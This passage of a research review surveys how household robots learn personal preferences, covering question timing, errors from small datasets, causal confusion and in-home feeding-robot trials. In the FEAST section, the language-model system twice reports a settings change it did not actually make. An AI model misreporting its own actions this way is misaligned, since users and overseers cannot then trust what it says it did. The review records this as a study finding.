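| Label | "Can I carry it like this?" | 14 s | 3 s | 3 | 10 |
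| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to carry it from here?" | 7 s | 24 s | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | "Does the distance from the laptop matter?" | 10 s | 7 s | 13 | 5 |

Feature questions took no longer overall than label questions, and participants considered them significantly smarter. The differences in ease weren't statistically significant. Each kind of question also went with a different skill, so differences between the cereal and salt skills could explain part of the result.

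The robot learns more from some answers than from others. If the owner says "no" to a label question, the robot doesn't know whether the height, the speed or the route was wrong. A "yes" can still be valuable, because the owner may be approving a movement they would have found hard to demonstrate. Feature questions cover one thing at a time but are harder to understand. Five participants needed the experimenter to repeat at least one, and excluding those cases, answers took only 4 seconds on average. A plain yes or no can also mislead the robot. One participant said yes to a question about pouring, but noted in the questionnaire that the answer was true only for a full box of cereal.

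These results suggest a quicker version of Merker and colleagues' method, which they also propose. The robot would first ask whether the distance from the laptop matters, and request demonstrations only if the answer is yes. An owner who doesn't care about the laptop would be spared three demonstrations of about 17 seconds each, or about 50 seconds in total. However, people might say that almost anything matters when asked directly. If so, the robot would still need a demonstration or a comparison to learn how much it matters.

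### Who should start, and at what moment?

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak (2010) found that people preferred a robot that asked questions, which they thought was more intelligent and easier to teach than one that learned passively. But Cakmak and Thomaz note that people don't enjoy constant questions, and sometimes ignore ones they consider bad.

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied when a robot should ask. Its system uses smart glasses to share the owner's view with the robot. When the owner picks up a cup, a language model lists what the robot would need to know to help with it later, such as whose it is or what they drink from it. The model scores each gap in the robot's knowledge from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the owner is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness. The system multiplies the two scores and asks about the gap with the highest product.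 If someone is drinking from the cup, it might ask what they usually drink from it.

Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tidied three sets of five objects in a laboratory arranged like a home. For one set, they decided what to tell the robot as they tidied. For another, the robot asked questions afterwards, and for the third, it asked questions while they tidied. The first four rows of the table show average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean a greater burden.

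| | Participant decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Having to recall how they handled an object | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Interruption | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Overall workload | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Letting the robot choose the topics had the clearest benefit, whether it asked during the task or later. One participant said that how they used an object and where they kept it were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own". Asking during the task also meant people didn't have to remember what they had done. There is only weak evidence that asking then interrupted them more, because the overall difference between the three conditions wasn't statistically significant.

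Eleven of the 18 participants ranked the same schedule first, but that doesn't justify imposing it on everyone. Some preferred to finish tidying and then answer in comfort, and one wanted to be able to pause the questions when busy. Because of delays, some well-chosen questions arrived after the person had moved on to another object. When the robot replied only that it had remembered an answer, one participant objected, "I don't know what you remembered."

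Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether the robot learned more accurately under some conditions than others, and their questions were about objects, not movement. An owner could probably judge a safe distance more easily while looking at the mug and the laptop than an hour later, but they didn't test this.

### When the request is vague

Sometimes the owner starts the exchange but doesn't say exactly what they want. "Help me with the laundry" could mean fetching the detergent, picking up a sock or loading the machine. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) has the robot offer a short list of suggestions based on what the owner usually wants help with. An open question such as "What would you like me to do?" would leave the owner to spell out the task.

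The robot watches which chores the owner does alone and which they hand over. An image-and-language model rates the demands of each chore, such as lifting, bending and reaching overhead, and a simple statistical model learns which demands lead the owner to ask for help. When a vague request comes in, the system generates possible tasks and gives each one two scores:

overall score = relevance to the situation × likelihood that this owner wants help with it

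Suppose an owner usually asks for help with heavy objects. Loading a few shirts might score 0.9 for relevance but only 0.3 for the owner's preference, for a product of 0.27. Fetching a heavy bottle of detergent might score 0.7 for relevance and 0.9 for preference, for a product of 0.63, so the robot would suggest fetching the detergent first.

Aliasghari and Nejat tested the system on videos of a person who tended to ask for help with reaching up, bending down or heavy lifting, depending on the scenario. Each video ended with the vague request about laundry. At least one of the top two suggestions suited the person and helped start the washing machine in 9 of the 10 reaching trials, all 10 bending trials and all 10 lifting trials. When the researchers removed the preference score, neither suggestion involved the right kind of help in 7 of the 10 reaching trials and 6 of the 10 lifting trials.

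Generating the suggestions took about a minute on average, which is long enough that many owners would have picked up the sock themselves. A faster setting took 20 to 24 seconds but was less reliable for reaching and lifting. The researchers haven't yet tested whether owners want the suggested help. The system also treats doing a chore alone as a sign that the person prefers to, but they may not know that the robot can do it.

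### When is a question worth the interruption?

A simple rule is to ask when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of interrupting:

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of interrupting

Here p is the probability that the robot's best guess is right. Suppose a question causes the owner 1 point of annoyance, and the robot's best guess is that the owner doesn't mind the mug passing close to the laptop.

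| Situation | p | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mug | 80% | 10 | 2.0 | Ask |
| Full mug, after more teaching | 95% | 10 | 0.5 | Go ahead |
| Empty mug | 80% | 2 | 0.4 | Go ahead |

If the owner is on the phone and the penalty for interrupting is 3 points, asking about the full mug is no longer worthwhile under the rule. The robot can still avoid the risk without asking by taking the detour, which wastes only three seconds if it turns out to be unnecessary.

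Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied similar reasoning to a calendar assistant, with doing nothing as a third option. The software does nothing if the user probably doesn't want help, acts if they almost certainly do, and asks in between. The more deeply the user is concentrating on something else, the more likely it should be that they want help before the software acts. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) discourages the robot from asking several questions in a row by setting a penalty for interrupting that is highest just after a question and then falls steadily.

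The simple rule assumes that the owner's answer is always right. Pathak and Krishna (2026) allowed for mistaken answers in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, a study of robots that had failed at a task and had to work out why. They deducted 10 more points for a wrong repair than for a correct one, and 3 points for each question. With perfect answers, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 70% sure of its diagnosis. They assumed that people answer correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%, which lowers the threshold to about 59%.

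The rule also needs a realistic value for p. Pathak and Krishna tested six fairly small image-and-language models in simulation and found that the models' reported confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right. Quadrupling the penalty for asking a question didn't change how often they asked, either. Larger models may do better, but designers would be wise to measure how often a robot's guesses are correct instead of relying on the model's reported confidence.

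An answer is also worth little if it won't change what the robot does. Information gain, which the robot can use to choose comparisons, doesn't account for this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate possible answers to a question and estimate how much each would improve the assistant's next action. In simulated household tasks, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than always asking. A language model simulated the users, so the test didn't measure how real people would feel about the questions.

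In a separate test on ambiguous written questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct the assistant after it had answered. With that option, their method often showed no advantage to asking first. The same reasoning applies to a mug put on the wrong shelf, because the owner can easily have it moved, but not to coffee spilled into a keyboard.

Over several days, the robot also has to ration its questions. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, gave a simulated robot a limited number of questions and scored it by dividing its accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 80% of the time and asks once every four steps scores 0.8/1.25, or 0.64, slightly better than the 0.6 scored by one that never asks and is right 60% of the time. This score is easy to calculate, but it treats mistakes with a full mug and an empty one as equally bad.

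A lasting preference can justify a question that a single trip wouldn't. When the robot was 95% sure, the expected loss from guessing was only 0.5 points, so it went ahead without asking. But if the owner would put up with the wrong route for ten trips without correcting it, the expected loss rises to 5 points, and asking on the first day is worth the 1-point penalty.

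## What errors come from very small personal datasets?

A personal dataset is all the feedback one person or household has given the robot. It may contain only four or five examples of any one preference, and several explanations usually fit them all. The table groups the resulting errors by cause.

| Cause | What the owner does | What the robot then gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A coincidence taken for a preference | Asks for quiet four times while the baby sleeps, with the hall light on each time | Works quietly whenever the hall light is on |
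| A rule drawn too broadly | Takes a wet glass off the piano | Clears away the metronome too |
| A rule drawn too narrowly | Moves a glass of water away from the laptop | Puts a mug of coffee beside the laptop |
| One careless answer that outweighs the rest | Taps the wrong video after several correct choices | Switches to the route the owner dislikes |
| Examples from one room applied to another | Teaches it to scrub the kitchen worktop hard | Scrubs the varnished desk in the study just as hard |

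More examples of the same kind would reduce only some of these errors. They wouldn't help if the owner had neglected a feature in every example, or if the robot had no feature that could explain a correction.

### How often coincidences happen

Suppose the robot records 20 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with the owner's preference, such as whether the radio is on. Assume that each feature is equally likely to be yes or no in each example, independently of everything else. The chance that one of them matches the owner's choices in all four examples is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Its opposite, such as the radio being off, has the same chance. The average number of perfect matches is therefore:

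2 × number of features / 2^(number of examples) = 2 × 20 / 2⁴ = 2.5

| Examples | Average number of perfect matches by chance | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 93% |
| 6 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 8 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 4% |

Each extra example halves the number of coincidences, so a robot with 20,000 irrelevant features would need only about ten more examples than one with 20. That would be manageable if the assumptions held, but examples from one home tend to resemble each other. Suppose each feature is "yes" 90% of the time, and the owner also says yes 90% of the time. A feature then matches a given choice 82% of the time, and on average four of the 20 features still match all of the first eight choices. If the laptop always stands by the window, "away from the laptop" and "away from the window" will fit equally well no matter how many examples the owner gives.

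*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of causal confusion in learning from comparisons, where the robot bases its scores on something that merely accompanies what the person wants. The researchers generated 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, trained a reward function on them, and had the robot search for the behaviour that scored highest.

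| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Task success with the learned reward function | Task success with the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The robot learned to prefer the spoon further back instead of closer to the mouth, so it scored a spoon behind the person's head higher than one at the mouth. The new comparisons didn't expose the mistake because they showed the same kinds of movement as the old ones. A household will never supply 52,326 comparisons, but the result shows that even this many can't make up for a lack of variety.

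Later research has found the same problem elsewhere. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats it as a form of causal confusion that arises while a robot learns a reward function. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds it in general-purpose robot models, which train on many datasets, and attributes it to too little variety within each dataset and large differences between them.

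*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls happened more often against a white background, and the robot came to rely on the background colour. Software identified the demonstrations that caused the failures, and after the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

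### How far one correction reaches

A robot has to decide which other situations a correction applies to. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the correction's reach. In its example, a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of the table, and the person says, "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. If someone then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot is acceptable under the first rule but not under the second.

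A robot that only remembers individual corrections tends to apply them too narrowly, while one that turns them into rules may apply them too broadly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared these approaches at 150 simulated sites, each with a hidden requirement about which object to move or where to put it. The robot gained a point for an acceptable action, lost one for an unacceptable action, and scored zero if it did not act. The table shows the average score per job.

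| What the robot used | Every situation new | About 62% of situations repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of similar situations | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| General rules and patterns | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Both, with memory deciding in near-identical situations | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Rules did better in new situations and memory in familiar ones, so it makes sense to use both. The best score was well below the 0.86 of a robot that knew the true requirement. The researchers made the task harder by removing the correct rule from the robot's list of options, but a real owner's preference may well be missing from the list too.

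A language model can also do this. In a smaller simulated test of 120 jobs, GPT-6.1 Sol, which kept its own examples and editable notes, completed 94 acceptably, compared with 96 for the combined method. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted fewer wrong actions (9 versus 13) but asked more optional questions (11 versus 6). The test included only six series of jobs, which is too few to show which is better.

Language models tend to apply preferences too broadly. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested text assistants that remember what their users like. Even leading models applied these preferences inappropriately in messages to third parties. Models that followed preferences more closely also over-applied them more, and prompting models to be selective didn't fully solve the problem. A robot that keeps its owner's preferences in the same kind of memory could easily carry a habit from family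 dinners to a meal with guests.

Ramachandruni and Chernova found two opposite errors when they had language models summarise how people arrange their shelves. TidyBot's method was given one past arrangement and fitted its rules too closely to it. Another method summed up several arrangements in a single description and put too many similar objects together. On identical shelves, 43–45% of online raters considered the second method's arrangement a perfect match for the person's preferences. Where there were several kinds of surface, such as shelves and a table, only 7% did.

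Owners sometimes create overly narrow rules themselves by describing only the scene in front of them. *Precise but Natural Specification for Robot Tasks* (2018) gives the example of someone who defines "visit red triangle" as "move right", which fails when the triangle is somewhere else.

### When one answer outweighs the rest

In the earlier example of learning from comparisons, a careless answer cancelled out one good answer. A careless answer can do more damage if the robot's model treats the question as easy.

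Suppose the robot again starts with equal odds that its owner cares about the laptop or about speed. The owner, who cares about the laptop, correctly answers three questions in which the two options differ by only 0.5 points. With β at 1, each answer multiplies the odds by e^0.5, so the probability that the owner cares about the laptop rises to 82%. The owner then taps the wrong video in a fourth question, where the options differ by 3 points. Under the noisily rational model, people rarely get such an easy question wrong, so the robot divides the odds by e³, or about 20, and the probability falls to 18%.

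If the robot repeats the fourth question and the owner answers correctly, the probability returns to 82%. Repeating any question whose answer sharply contradicts the earlier ones would therefore be a sensible precaution. Each repeat would take the owner about 12 seconds, at the pace of people who used the ordinary interface in the FARPLS study.

A single stray example can mislead the robot. Ramachandruni and Chernova report that their method is sensitive to odd placements, such as a coffee mug that someone once left in the fridge. Errors can also be hard to detect. When Tien and colleagues added errors to their simulated answers, the reward function still predicted new comparisons accurately, but the robot's behaviour became much worse.

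### From one room to another

*LIBERO-PeRM*, by Li and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on what happens when the surroundings change. Its simulated tasks cover 37 preferences. Eight are about movement (such as moving higher), 14 are about how to perform an action (such as picking something up by its handle), and 15 are about which object or place to choose. Fifteen people rated how plausible these preferences were in a home, with an average rating of 8.35 out of 10.

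Without training on preferences, none of the six vision-language-action models averaged more than 28% for satisfying any of the three types of preference. The strongest, π0.5, scored exactly a quarter of its task success rate on movement and on actions. It would get this score if every completed task earned the lowest passing grade, so it may hardly have responded to the stated preferences. Its overall score of 38% is higher than its score on any of the three types, so it can't be their average. Training probably helped more than the reported rise from 38% to 82% suggests.

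Li and colleagues trained π0.5 in several ways. The table's first three columns show how well it satisfied each type of preference. The fourth shows how often it completed ordinary tasks with no stated preference, and the last shows how well it satisfied preferences it had to infer from a remark, such as "Guests will use them immediately" instead of "speed up".

| Training | Movement | Action | Choice of object or place | Ordinary tasks completed | Implied preferences |
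|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference demonstrations only | 85% | 77% | 85% | – | 43% |
| Ordinary and preference demonstrations mixed | 66% | 89% | 91% | 91% | 70% |
| Ordinary demonstrations first, then preferences | 67% | 72% | 81% | 52% | 68% |
| Preference demonstrations only, tested in a new layout | 43% | 27% | 21% | – | – |

The third row shows a risk of retraining a robot on its owner's preferences after it leaves the factory. The robot learned the preferences reasonably well but could then complete only about half of its ordinary tasks. Mixing in ordinary demonstrations prevented most of this damage, but the robot learned preferences about movement somewhat less well.

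In the new layout, the robot's main problem was completing the task. Its success rate fell from 85% to 37%. When it did complete a task, its score for satisfying the preference still averaged about 76%, compared with 97% in the original layout. An owner might conclude that the robot had forgotten the preference when it was actually having trouble operating in an unfamiliar room.

More demonstrations improved performance in new layouts, but results stayed poor when both the task and the layout were new. The larger datasets also covered more layouts, so Li and colleagues separated the effect of layout variety from that of dataset size by comparing datasets of about 2,250 demonstrations each. Training on five layouts with fewer demonstrations of each worked better than training on two layouts with many. Including the same scenes without the preference also helped, probably because the robot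 could then learn which parts of the behaviour belonged to the preference and which to the scene.

Combining preferences was also difficult. After learning two preferences separately, π0.5 averaged a satisfaction score of 25% when asked to follow both together, compared with 58% in the conditions it had trained on. When it had learned one preference alone and both together, it never satisfied the other alone. An owner who always teaches two preferences together may therefore struggle to get the robot to follow just one.

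When two preferences conflicted, the average satisfaction score fell from 63% to 48%, even though Li and colleagues counted only the preference the robot satisfied better. When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot completed the task in 33% of trials, followed the preference in 29%, and did neither in 38%. The tests didn't include asking the user which instruction mattered more.

All of this took place in simulation, with preferences stated in words and demonstrations generated by software. A household's dataset would be far smaller, so these results probably overstate how well the same training would work with a real owner's examples.

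### How little a short test proves

Suppose an owner watches the robot carry a mug past the laptop five times without a mistake. At 95% confidence, the robot's failure rate could still be as high as 45%, because a robot that fails on 45% of trips has about a 5% chance of completing five without a mistake (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

After ten successes in a row, the limit is still 26%. Lowering it to 10% takes 29 successes in a row, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. Few owners would watch that many trips, and even from 59 they would learn only about similar trips. As with replays, they may learn more from a single trip with the laptop moved.

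### What the remedies cost the owner

**Strong priors** require the least work from the owner. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model's general knowledge to rule out coincidences in a task where a robot arm carried a mug past a laptop and a person. The robot represented each moment as 19 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", the language model marked which numbers mattered. Training then penalized the robot's reward function if its score changed when only an irrelevant number changed.

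In simulation, this method worked well with five demonstrations per preference. A method that received the same instructions but didn't mark the relevant numbers needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average. However, the robot had already trained on 40 other preferences, so its results didn't come only from the five demonstrations and a language model.

The owner's only extra work is to say what matters, but people are often vague. When someone said only "Stay away", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and suggested possible meanings, which included the right one 76% of the time. Priors also work less well for owners with unusual preferences, like the one who wanted the cloth rabbit in the laundry basket.

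**Asking for the reason** behind a choice can directly separate a preference from a coincidence. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on comparisons in which the preferred trajectory always involved the larger of two cubes. In the pick-up task, the larger cube was always red. They then swapped the colours. Using camera images, a robot trained without reasons identified the better trajectory only 17% of the time, so it was mostly following the colour. With the reason "the cube is larger" attached to each comparison, accuracy was 71%.

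The robot has to use the reasons well, since a simpler way of adding them raised accuracy to only 29%. The owner might not have to give a reason every time. In a version of the task without camera images, accuracy was 82% with a reason for every comparison and 78% with a reason for a quarter of them. But the reasons came from software and were always correct.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward functions are more accurate when people explain their choices. Thirty-six participants each answered 30 questions about which of two mushrooms was better, according to preferences the researchers gave them. One group only chose a mushroom, another also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and a third also described what mattered in their own words. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward functions.

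The method assumes that anything a person doesn't mention is irrelevant to that choice. If a person choosing between two mushrooms mentions only colour and shape, the robot can swap the mushrooms' weights and treat the result as another example with the same answer. With three unmentioned features, one answer yields seven extra examples. If the person cared about one of those features but forgot to mention it, some of the extra examples could be wrong.

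People who compared features without describing what mattered took significantly longer and were more frustrated than those who only chose a mushroom. Those who also described what mattered showed no significant increase in time or frustration, but with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in either.

**Varied examples** help when two features always occur together. Li and colleagues' results suggest that an owner giving five demonstrations should use different layouts. A demonstration by hand takes about 17 to 24 seconds, so moving the laptop, chairs and mug between demonstrations could take longer than the teaching itself. The robot could reduce this work by asking for the one change that would best distinguish between its remaining explanations of the demonstrations.

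Holding back some examples as a test takes no extra time from the owner if they have already given enough, but it leaves the robot with fewer to learn from. If there are 20 irrelevant features and eight examples, a robot that learns from six will have an average of 0.63 coincidental matches. The other two examples rule out three-quarters of these, leaving 0.16, the same number as if the robot had learned from all eight. Holding examples back therefore doesn't remove more coincidences, but it can show that the robot chose the wrong rule.

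Passing such a small test means little, since two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Tien and colleagues' results also show that the test examples need to differ from the ones the robot learned from. The owner's everyday feedback may be a better source of tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' robot predicts each of the owner's verdicts before learning from it, and gives more weight to whichever of its methods has predicted best. This tests the robot on every correction without giving the owner extra work.

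## Does the teaching hold up in real homes?

Most studies so far took place in a laboratory, online or in simulation, and lasted a single session. In a home, the light changes, people move the furniture, and the owner has to live with the results of earlier teaching. The few researchers who have tested adjustable robots in homes found that people could get the behaviour they wanted, though usually with a researcher nearby to help.

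### Five days with a feeding robot

The most detailed evidence comes from *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), a study of a robot arm that feeds people who can't feed themselves. The researchers first asked 21 care recipients what they would want to change about such a robot, and sorted the answers into 46 types of request. People often wanted opposite things. One wanted the robot to move as fast as it could, while another had to eat slowly for medical reasons. By the researchers' own assessment, FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier systems.

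FEAST gives each of the robot's skills adjustable settings. For picking up a bite, these include the speed (low, medium or high), the wait before the robot continues by itself (5 to 100 seconds) and whether it asks for confirmation. The user types or speaks a request, and GPT-4o translates it into new settings. Separate software rejects any value outside the permitted range, and GPT-4o then tells the user what has changed. Users can also teach the robot a new gesture, such as holding the mouth open for five seconds, by recording a few examples of it and a few of other movements.

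Two people, one with multiple sclerosis and the other with a spinal cord injury, used the robot in their own homes over five days in January 2025. After a practice meal, each ate three meals with it: one alone, one in front of the television and one with company. The robot picked up food successfully in 89% of attempts on average and delivered it in 93%. Both felt more in control than with a human caregiver, and one found it easier to tell the robot what they wanted.

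The two participants made 29 requests for changes in total. The participant with multiple sclerosis made ten at the first meal and three at each of the other two, while the other participant made six, four and three. The researchers had carried the settings over from the first meal, so the later requests were mainly about what was different at each new meal. For example, one participant who was eating with company asked for the arm to move back after every bite because it blocked the view of their companion.

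Some changes took several attempts:

| Request | What the system did | What it took to fix |
|---|---|---|
| "Feed me as fast as you can" | Sped up drinks and face wipes, but not the fork | A question and a second request, which sped up only the picking up of food |
| Use a button to signal the end of a sip | Required the button for food and face wipes too | Two questions and four more requests |
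| "Top show continue confirmation pages", apparently a slip for "Stop" | Turned the confirmation pages on | A corrected request |

The second row shows a rule that was too broad, which the participant discovered by asking the robot how a transfer ended. Other preferences had no matching setting. FEAST had only one setting for how deep to dip food, so a participant who wanted more ranch dressing on potato wedges than on chicken had to keep changing it between bites. Over the days, participants also forgot which settings they had chosen and which gesture the robot was waiting for.

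The researchers stepped in 18 times over the six meals: eight times for the web interface, seven for hardware, twice for a robot skill and once for a personalised setting. They also gave 20 explanations, several of them about how to word a request. An owner at home alone wouldn't have this help. Two further meals ended early, one because the participant ran out of time and the other because the arm fell, probably after a drop in voltage.

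Both participants were co-authors who had worked with the team since 2022. To test the system on a newcomer, Jenamani and colleagues asked an occupational therapist to invent ten situations and adjust the robot for each. The therapist preferred the adjusted robot every time. But in one situation, the system twice reported that it would no longer wait for a signal before feeding, although it had changed something else. The therapist got the right answer only by asking directly whether a signal was still needed.

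### Ten meals, ten sets of adjustments

Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues report another five-day trial in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*. One man with a spinal cord injury, who was also a co-author, ate ten meals at home. He used a settings menu to choose where the robot arm waited, how close it came to his mouth and how fast it approached.

He began every meal by checking his saved settings, because the room had usually changed. He spent some days in bed and others in a wheelchair, and the plate, his laptop and the lighting were in different places. Once, light reflecting off his forehead confused the face detector, and a caregiver solved the problem by putting a cap on him. Even when he still wanted the arm out of his line of sight, the position that achieved this changed from meal to meal, so a robot that saves only the position will need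 teaching again each time.

The robot picked up at least 80% of bites by itself in five of the ten meals. In the other five, the user often steered it. He worked out that if he saved the right waiting position, he could bring the fork to his mouth by pressing a single button, which the researchers hadn't anticipated. He also expected caregivers to lose patience if setup took too long and say, "Let me just feed you."

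In both trials, people mainly changed settings, which is closer to customisation than to personalisation. The trials are good evidence that some people can keep adjusting a robot to their daily lives, but they provide little evidence about whether a robot can infer a preference from a few pushes or comparisons and still have it right a week later.

### Longer stays with simpler robots

Some robots have stayed in homes for longer, but most of these talk, give reminders or lead exercises. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) describes a small robot that guided people through therapy exercises at home for six weeks. In *Co-STAR* (2026), nine people with dementia had a robot at home for a week and completed 31 sessions of mental exercises. Often technical problems, not a lack of motivation, kept them from doing more.

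Families have told household robots what they want in very simple ways. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families typed their schedules, interests and reminders into a shared spreadsheet and could edit it throughout the robot's stay of about a week. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers worked with each family beforehand and wrote a day-by-day plan for the robot to follow for about four days.

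Ease of adjustment seems to matter over longer periods as well. The review *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) describes a British care home where staff used the humanoid robot Pepper for about an hour a day over three months. Their success depended on how easily they could tailor its activities, and unreliability and lack of time hindered them. In follow-up work, a simple phone app let care staff change what the robot did with less help from technicians.

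A Georgia Tech study may soon show how well people can teach a robot physical tasks over several visits. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's design but reports no results yet. The researchers plan to recruit nurses, relatives and others who care for older adults and have no background in robotics or computer science. Participants will guide a pair of robot arms by hand in the Aware Home, a house the university uses for research.

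One group will make three visits. On the first, they will watch videos of an expert dividing tasks into skills and demonstrating them. On the second, they will teach new tasks with the three kinds of help from *Teaching the Teacher*: replays, augmented reality and a language model's advice. On the third, they will teach tasks of their own choosing. The other group will skip the first visit. The researchers will compare how much of each task the robot completes, how well participants predict that amount, and what they think of the experience.

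The first group will also get more practice, which could explain any advantage it has. The researchers plan to adjust for this statistically. Participants won't live with the robot between visits, so the study can't show whether they would still be happy with their teaching after a month.

### What companies have put into homes

Several household robots reached customers in 2026, but people operate some of them remotely. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reported in July that a start-up was offering cleaning to selected applicants for $30 an hour. Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026) reports that the company, Tau Robotics, usually sends two robots, each operated by a person in a central location with help from AI. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*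 (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reports that an operator in a virtual-reality headset also controls NEO, a humanoid that 1X sells for about $20,000.

Remote operation raises questions about privacy and makes it hard to tell what the robot has learned. An operator who hears "keep the spray away from the piano" can simply do so. If a different operator takes over the following week, the robot will keep following the preference only if someone wrote it down or the company trained the robot on it. Customer satisfaction is therefore not evidence that the robot can learn preferences.

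The SeeLight S1, a wheeled humanoid from a company in Wuhan, is supposed to work by itself. In June, 闫 (2026) reported in *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* that the company would lend 100 of them to ordinary households free of charge, starting in the third quarter. Shen and Du (2026) wrote in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that the first 100 had already "entered household testing", but the robots they described were working in a model apartment, and the company told them that real households would join in the third quarter. Both reports predate the planned start, so they don't show whether the home trial went ahead.

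The company says the S1 takes spoken commands and "keeps learning through daily use". This could mean that each robot learns its owner's preferences, or that the company collects data from every home to improve the software for everyone. The company does plan to collect data, with participants' consent, and to give them ways to send feedback. Neither report describes a way for owners to correct a preference themselves or see what the robot has stored.

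Slowness would also limit teaching. According to Shen and Du, people who had tried robot housekeeping complained that folding one garment often took over ten minutes. At that speed, an owner would need more than 20 minutes to watch two attempts and say which was better.

### When preferences change

Users' preferences can change after a robot has learned them. An owner who buys a spill-proof keyboard may stop caring how close the robot carries coffee to it. Care recipients interviewed for FEAST expected their needs to change as their illness progressed, and even within a day as they tired. A robot that gives old feedback as much weight as new will be slow to adapt to these changes.

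Suppose, as in the earlier example of comparisons, that each answer multiplies or divides the odds that the owner cares about the laptop by e². After ten choices of the detour, the owner changes their mind. The robot needs ten contrary answers just to return to even odds, and an eleventh to change its behaviour. It could instead discount its old evidence whenever a new answer arrives:

new log-odds = d × old log-odds ± 2

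The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each answer adds 2 to the log-odds or subtracts 2 from them, and d sets how much of the old evidence the robot keeps.

| | d = 1 (keeps everything) | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| After ten choices of the detour | 20 | 8.9 |
| After one contrary answer | 18 | 5.1 |
| After two | 16 | 2.1 |
| After three | 14 | −0.3 |

With d at 0.8, the robot reverses a learned preference after three contrary answers, even if they came from a guest or were given on an unusual day. If it instead discounts answers by how much time has passed, it may lose preferences that seldom come up, such as how to set the table for a yearly family dinner. The robot should not discount information about a nut allergy at all.

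Owners can avoid the wait by stating the change. The robot then has to distinguish "no ham today" from "I've stopped eating ham". In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores preferences in words, with a separate profile for each user. Its planning software has instructions to save lasting preferences and keep temporary requests within the current conversation. After each task, a second program checks the conversation for anything the planner missed. When a user revises or withdraws a preference, the system replaces or deletes the entry. It records where things are separately, and has to update that record whenever the robot finds that something has moved.

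The researchers tested CarryOn on a real robot arm in a laboratory. They counted how many of the steps CarryOn chose were right, regardless of how well the arm carried them out.

| Task | What the robot had to go on | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Make a sandwich | Full instructions in the request | 24 of 24 |
| | A preference from before a restart | 24 of 24 |
| | A preference the user had since changed | 20 of 24 |
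| Pack for an activity | No personal habits | 16 of 20 |
| | The user's habits | 16 of 16 |
| | The user's habits, with another user's also stored | 16 of 18 |
| Find covered food | A correct memory of where it was | 12 of 12 |
| | A memory that was out of date | 9 of 12 |

The robot made no mistakes when it recalled what it had learned, but made some when it had to revise it. With so few steps, the difference could be due to chance. But if the true error rate after a change is one in six and errors are independent, a three-step sandwich would contain at least one mistake 42% of the time.

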